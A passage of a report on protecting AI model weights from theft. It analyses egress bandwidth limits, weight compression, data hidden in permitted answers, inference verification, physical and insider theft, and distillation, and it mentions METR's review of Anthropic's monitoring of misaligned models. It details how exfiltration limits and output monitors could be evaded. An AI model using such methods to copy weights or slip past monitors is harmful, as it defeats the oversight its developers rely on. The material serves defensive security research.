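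The argument then centered on who counts as an insider. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought the word could include people at partner companies and pointed to a US government definition that seemed to support him. Habryka thought it plainly meant Anthropic's own staff, and at most its contractors too. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise of protection, while he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at partners had authorized access to the weights.

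The policy's wording supports Habryka on one point. It defined sophisticated insiders as those with access to "systems that process model weights", a much larger group than those with authorized access to the weights. A data centre manager, for example, may have physical access to a machine without permission to read anything on it. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorized access and, even after asking around, was not sure why the policy was worded differently. He guessed that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights.

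They also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Karnofsky did not think executives would support one, at least until AI was far more capable. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected that it would be a felony and that a company like Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite the risk. Even so, he estimated only about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected mostly to what Anthropic had promised. He thought it was reasonable for Anthropic not to defend against major competitors for the time being, as long as Anthropic made that clear in its policy.

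Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report still uses almost the same definition of sophisticated insiders, based on access to systems that process weights, and leaves unclear whether a cloud provider's employees count.

This is relevant to who controls the egress limits, but it doesn't show whether they work. A cloud company generally owns the network equipment in its data centres, and its staff might be able to remove a limit that runs on that equipment. Anthropic has not explained how it enforces its limits in those data centres.

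### Other outside assessments

Reactions to the August report also concern Anthropic's security as a whole. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company was still taking only ASL-3 precautions and still treating states as out of scope. He thought the theft of "Model 2", an unreleased model whose existence the report disclosed, would be extremely bad. ai.rud.is gave Anthropic credit for stating openly that theft by states was out of scope, which is compatible with Mowshowitz's criticism of the protection itself.

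METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, had access to more of the report because it reviewed the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The chapter they assessed includes a passage on weight security, which is listed in the contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) among the measures that block harmful actions by a model. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the document and called their review "relatively lightweight", so it cannot serve as a test of the egress limits.

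No public test of Anthropic's egress limits appears to exist, though the company may well have run private ones. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it used simulated attacks and penetration testers, and that outside auditors had made important suggestions about the design of its ASL-3 controls, but it did not publish their findings. It also said that its security programme incorporates standards from the NIST catalogue, whose entry on preventing exfiltration calls for regular exfiltration tests.

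## What a bandwidth limit does not stop

An egress limit that works as intended still leaves ways to steal a model, or the knowledge behind it. A thief may be able to shrink the weights before sending them, or hide them in traffic that the limit has to allow. Other kinds of theft send almost no data over the limited connection.

### Compressed weights

Estimates based on the full size of the weights may overstate how long theft would take. Brown and colleagues report that a thief could compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 before sending them. Companies also compress their models, but usually by no more than a factor of four, because the compressed model has to run efficiently. A thief can accept a copy that works poorly at first and repair it with further training, which costs far less than training a new model.

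Their risk estimate uses a factor of 32. In the text-only example, this cuts the theft from 6,000 days to about 188 and raises the chance of going unnoticed from 0.25 to 83 percent. The same formula gives these results for other factors:

| Reduction in size | Time to steal the weights | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 days | 0.25% |
| 7 times | 857 days | 42% |
| 14 times | 429 days | 65% |
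| 32 times | 188 days | 83% |
| 100 times | 60 days | 94% |

How realistic each row is depends on how well the model works afterwards. Brown and colleagues tested two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 56.5 |
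| | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 28 times | 48.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 70.5 |
| | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model kept nearly all of its score when compressed to a fourteenth of its size, while the larger one lost nine points at 7 times compression. The comparison is not quite fair, because the larger model got only 50 million tokens of repair training against the smaller model's 1 billion. A thief with more computing power might do better. An existing compression method did about as well on the larger model at 5 and 7 times, so the new method clearly helped there only at 11 times.

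Neither model reached a factor of 32, let alone 100. The paper suggests that a factor of 160 may be possible for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but this estimate is based on how closely the decompressed weights matched the originals, because Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to fully test that model's abilities. They found that larger models tended to compress with less error, and frontier models are larger still, so a developer would be unwise to dismiss the higher figures.

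All these factors are relative to a model stored at 16 bits per parameter. If a company already stores its model at 4 bits, a fourteenfold reduction from 16 bits makes the file only 3.5 times smaller.

The simplest defense against compression is to base the limit on the compressed size of the weights. RAND's advice to treat the weights as a tenth of their actual size covers compression by a factor of seven but not fourteen. A cap on total egress, like the one in the proposal Redwood Research published, has to shrink by the same factor as the weights, which leaves less room for answers to customers.

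Defenders can also compress what they send. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chatbot text to 1.5 bits per token, a rate at which ten pages take up roughly 10,000 bits. The thief in Brown and colleagues' example hides 24,000 bits in the same ten pages uncompressed. If a limit held each account to 10,000 bits a day, even a thief who used the full allowance would need about 450 days instead of 188.

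Changing the weights themselves has helped less. Brown and colleagues gave a model extra training to make it harder to compress, but the gain was only 3 to 10 percent. They also tried regularly transforming the weights, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, though rebuilding a whole model looked much harder.

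Some researchers favour a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy of the weights was in use. It survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but it can help a developer recognise a stolen model and work out where it leaked.

### Data hidden in permitted answers

A service has to send answers, and a thief who controls the server can hide data in them. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Adam Karvonen, 2024) proposed a small language model that would block any outgoing text that looked unlike natural language. A commenter objected that a thief who controls the model's choice of words can encode data in natural text. The commenter added that if text is predictable enough to pass the filter, the defender would do better to compress it and let fewer bits out. Supporters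 replied that the filter would still reduce how much data fits in each message.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which Karvonen co-wrote, proposes a stricter test: whether the model would have produced this particular answer. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the computer generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. With the same prompt and seed, the model should make almost exactly the same choices again. The check has three steps:

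1. The server that handles customers' messages logs each request, the answer and the seed.
2. An isolated, trusted server picks a secret random sample from the log and runs it through its own copy of the model.
3. The trusted server flags tokens that the model would hardly ever have produced with that seed, and the security team investigates suspicious patterns.

The match is not perfect, because small rounding differences between machines sometimes lead to a different token. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens had more than one plausible candidate. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the choice among those candidates.

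Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted server can process the finished text in one pass instead of writing it token by token. The server also doesn't have to check every answer. If one answer in a hundred contains hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does.

The researchers tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts. On the largest, with 30 billion parameters, a thief who avoided being flagged could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. That slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends one terabyte a day, the minimum time rises from about one day to over 200 days.

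The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives "< 10⁻²", meaning under 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. The graphs plot the rate in percent, which suggests the lower figure is right. The rate is per token, so if errors are independent, a 500-token answer would contain at least one false flag about 5 percent of the time at the lower rate and almost every time at the higher one.

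The method also depends on several trust assumptions:

- The trusted server runs the correct code and is not itself a way to steal the weights.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The thief can neither predict nor influence which answers the server checks.
- The thief cannot choose or bias the seeds. The paper is inconsistent here, since its description of the attacker lets outside users set them.
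- Every outgoing message answers an incoming request.
- Nobody steals the hardware or sends data through side channels, such as the timing of messages.

A thief skilled enough to take over the inference servers might also reach the log or the trusted server. The trusted server is easier to defend because it can run slowly on separate hardware and only has to report its verdicts, so even a very tight egress limit would hardly affect it.

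The check detects theft but doesn't prevent it, unless the company holds back each answer until it passes. Many commercial services speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the text, and some versions of this technique would leave a thief more room to hide data.

The 200-day figure is for uncompressed weights. Compressing them fourteenfold would cut it to about two weeks, and compressing them 32-fold would cut it to six days. The figure is also based on a thief who can collect everything the service sends, while the thief in Brown and colleagues' example receives only 0.2 percent. If verification cut the usable share of that text from 10 to 0.5 percent, the 188-day theft would take about 3,750 days, with a 2 percent chance of going unnoticed. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate studies, but it suggests that verification could offset much of the thief's gain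 from compression.

### Images, audio and video

The verification experiments covered only text, and compressing the weights makes other media even riskier to send. If the weights were compressed to 1/32 of their size and each user also received one image a day, the thief in Brown and colleagues' example would finish in under four days. Adding half an hour of speech would cut this to about four and a half hours, and adding half an hour of video would cut it to seven minutes. These times assume that a tenth of the data can carry hidden bits, and Brown and colleagues note that images, sound and video may be able to hide more.

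Generating the media on separate servers, as Brown and colleagues suggest, would save a lot of bandwidth. At 150 words a minute, the text of half an hour's speech is about a thousandth the size of the recording.

If a language model under the strict limit passes text to a separate model that makes images or sound, the second model sits outside that limit, so the developer must accept a greater risk that it will be stolen. This arrangement is less suited to a model that produces images or sound directly. For direct output, Karvonen suggested using weaker models to compress the media before it leaves and reconstruct it outside, but he did not test this.

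### Thefts that need little or no bandwidth

Someone can carry a terabyte of weights out of a building on a pocket-sized drive without sending anything over the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* leaves physical theft out of its calculations, as do Brown and colleagues. Stopping physical theft takes guards, searches, tamper-resistant equipment and encryption of stored weights.

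An egress limit also applies to insiders with approved access, but some of them need to move whole models for their work, and others are authorized to change the limit or grant exceptions. The usual safeguard is to require a second person's approval and to keep the number of people with such powers small.

Companies also keep copies of the weights for backups, further training and research. A limit around the inference servers does not protect copies held elsewhere. Backups are usually encrypted, but the key is so small that no practical bandwidth limit would stop it from being stolen. The verification paper recommends protecting keys with dedicated hardware, and restricting and logging every backup restoration.

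An intruder may not need to take the weights. Someone who controls a server can run the model there and take only the answers, which may be a few kilobytes of text. This is less damaging than a stolen copy in one respect, because the intruder's use of the model ends when the company removes them. Verification might expose the misuse earlier, as long as the requests pass through the log.

Research secrets are also too small for a bandwidth limit to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework for weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Some of these take only a few sentences to explain, and the report finds that they lack a natural "size defense". RAND suggested a limit of 400KB an hour for researchers working with weights, which would let out about 65,000 words of plain text.

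The report lists 44 ways of stealing such secrets, most of which could also be used to steal weights. The twenty experts it consulted were most worried about people, including employees who give something away in conversation or at a conference. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

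Stolen weights work immediately, but a secret training method can be worth more because it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that only an organisation with enough computing power, data and skilled staff can take full advantage of such a method. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge among employees so that few people know everything. At the highest levels of protection, staff would also face limits on travel and could not work on these secrets remotely. These measures would seriously hinder researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different teams.

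Preventing theft of the weights also protects some of the techniques behind the model, because a thief can work them out from the weights.

### Distillation

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and companies also use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

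The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and Z.AI billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. CyberScoop quotes them calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's progress in AI.

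The volume of data involved is small. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security. If each answer was 500 words long, the answers came to about 48GB. That is about 5 percent of the size of a one-terabyte model, and less than 2 percent of the text that the service in Brown and colleagues' example sends in a day. An egress limit cannot distinguish these answers from those sent to other customers, and a limit tight enough to stop them would shut down the service.

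Defences against distillation therefore focus on who is asking and what they ask for. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* reports that the agencies urge companies to look for suspicious accounts and prompts and to share what they find with each other and with cloud providers. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

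A distilled model is usually less useful than the stolen weights would be. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through ordinary access typically perform much worse than the original. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, has argued that distilled models may not keep their abilities as developers get better at detecting distillation. But distillers don't need to break into anything, and they can repeat the process whenever a developer releases a better model.
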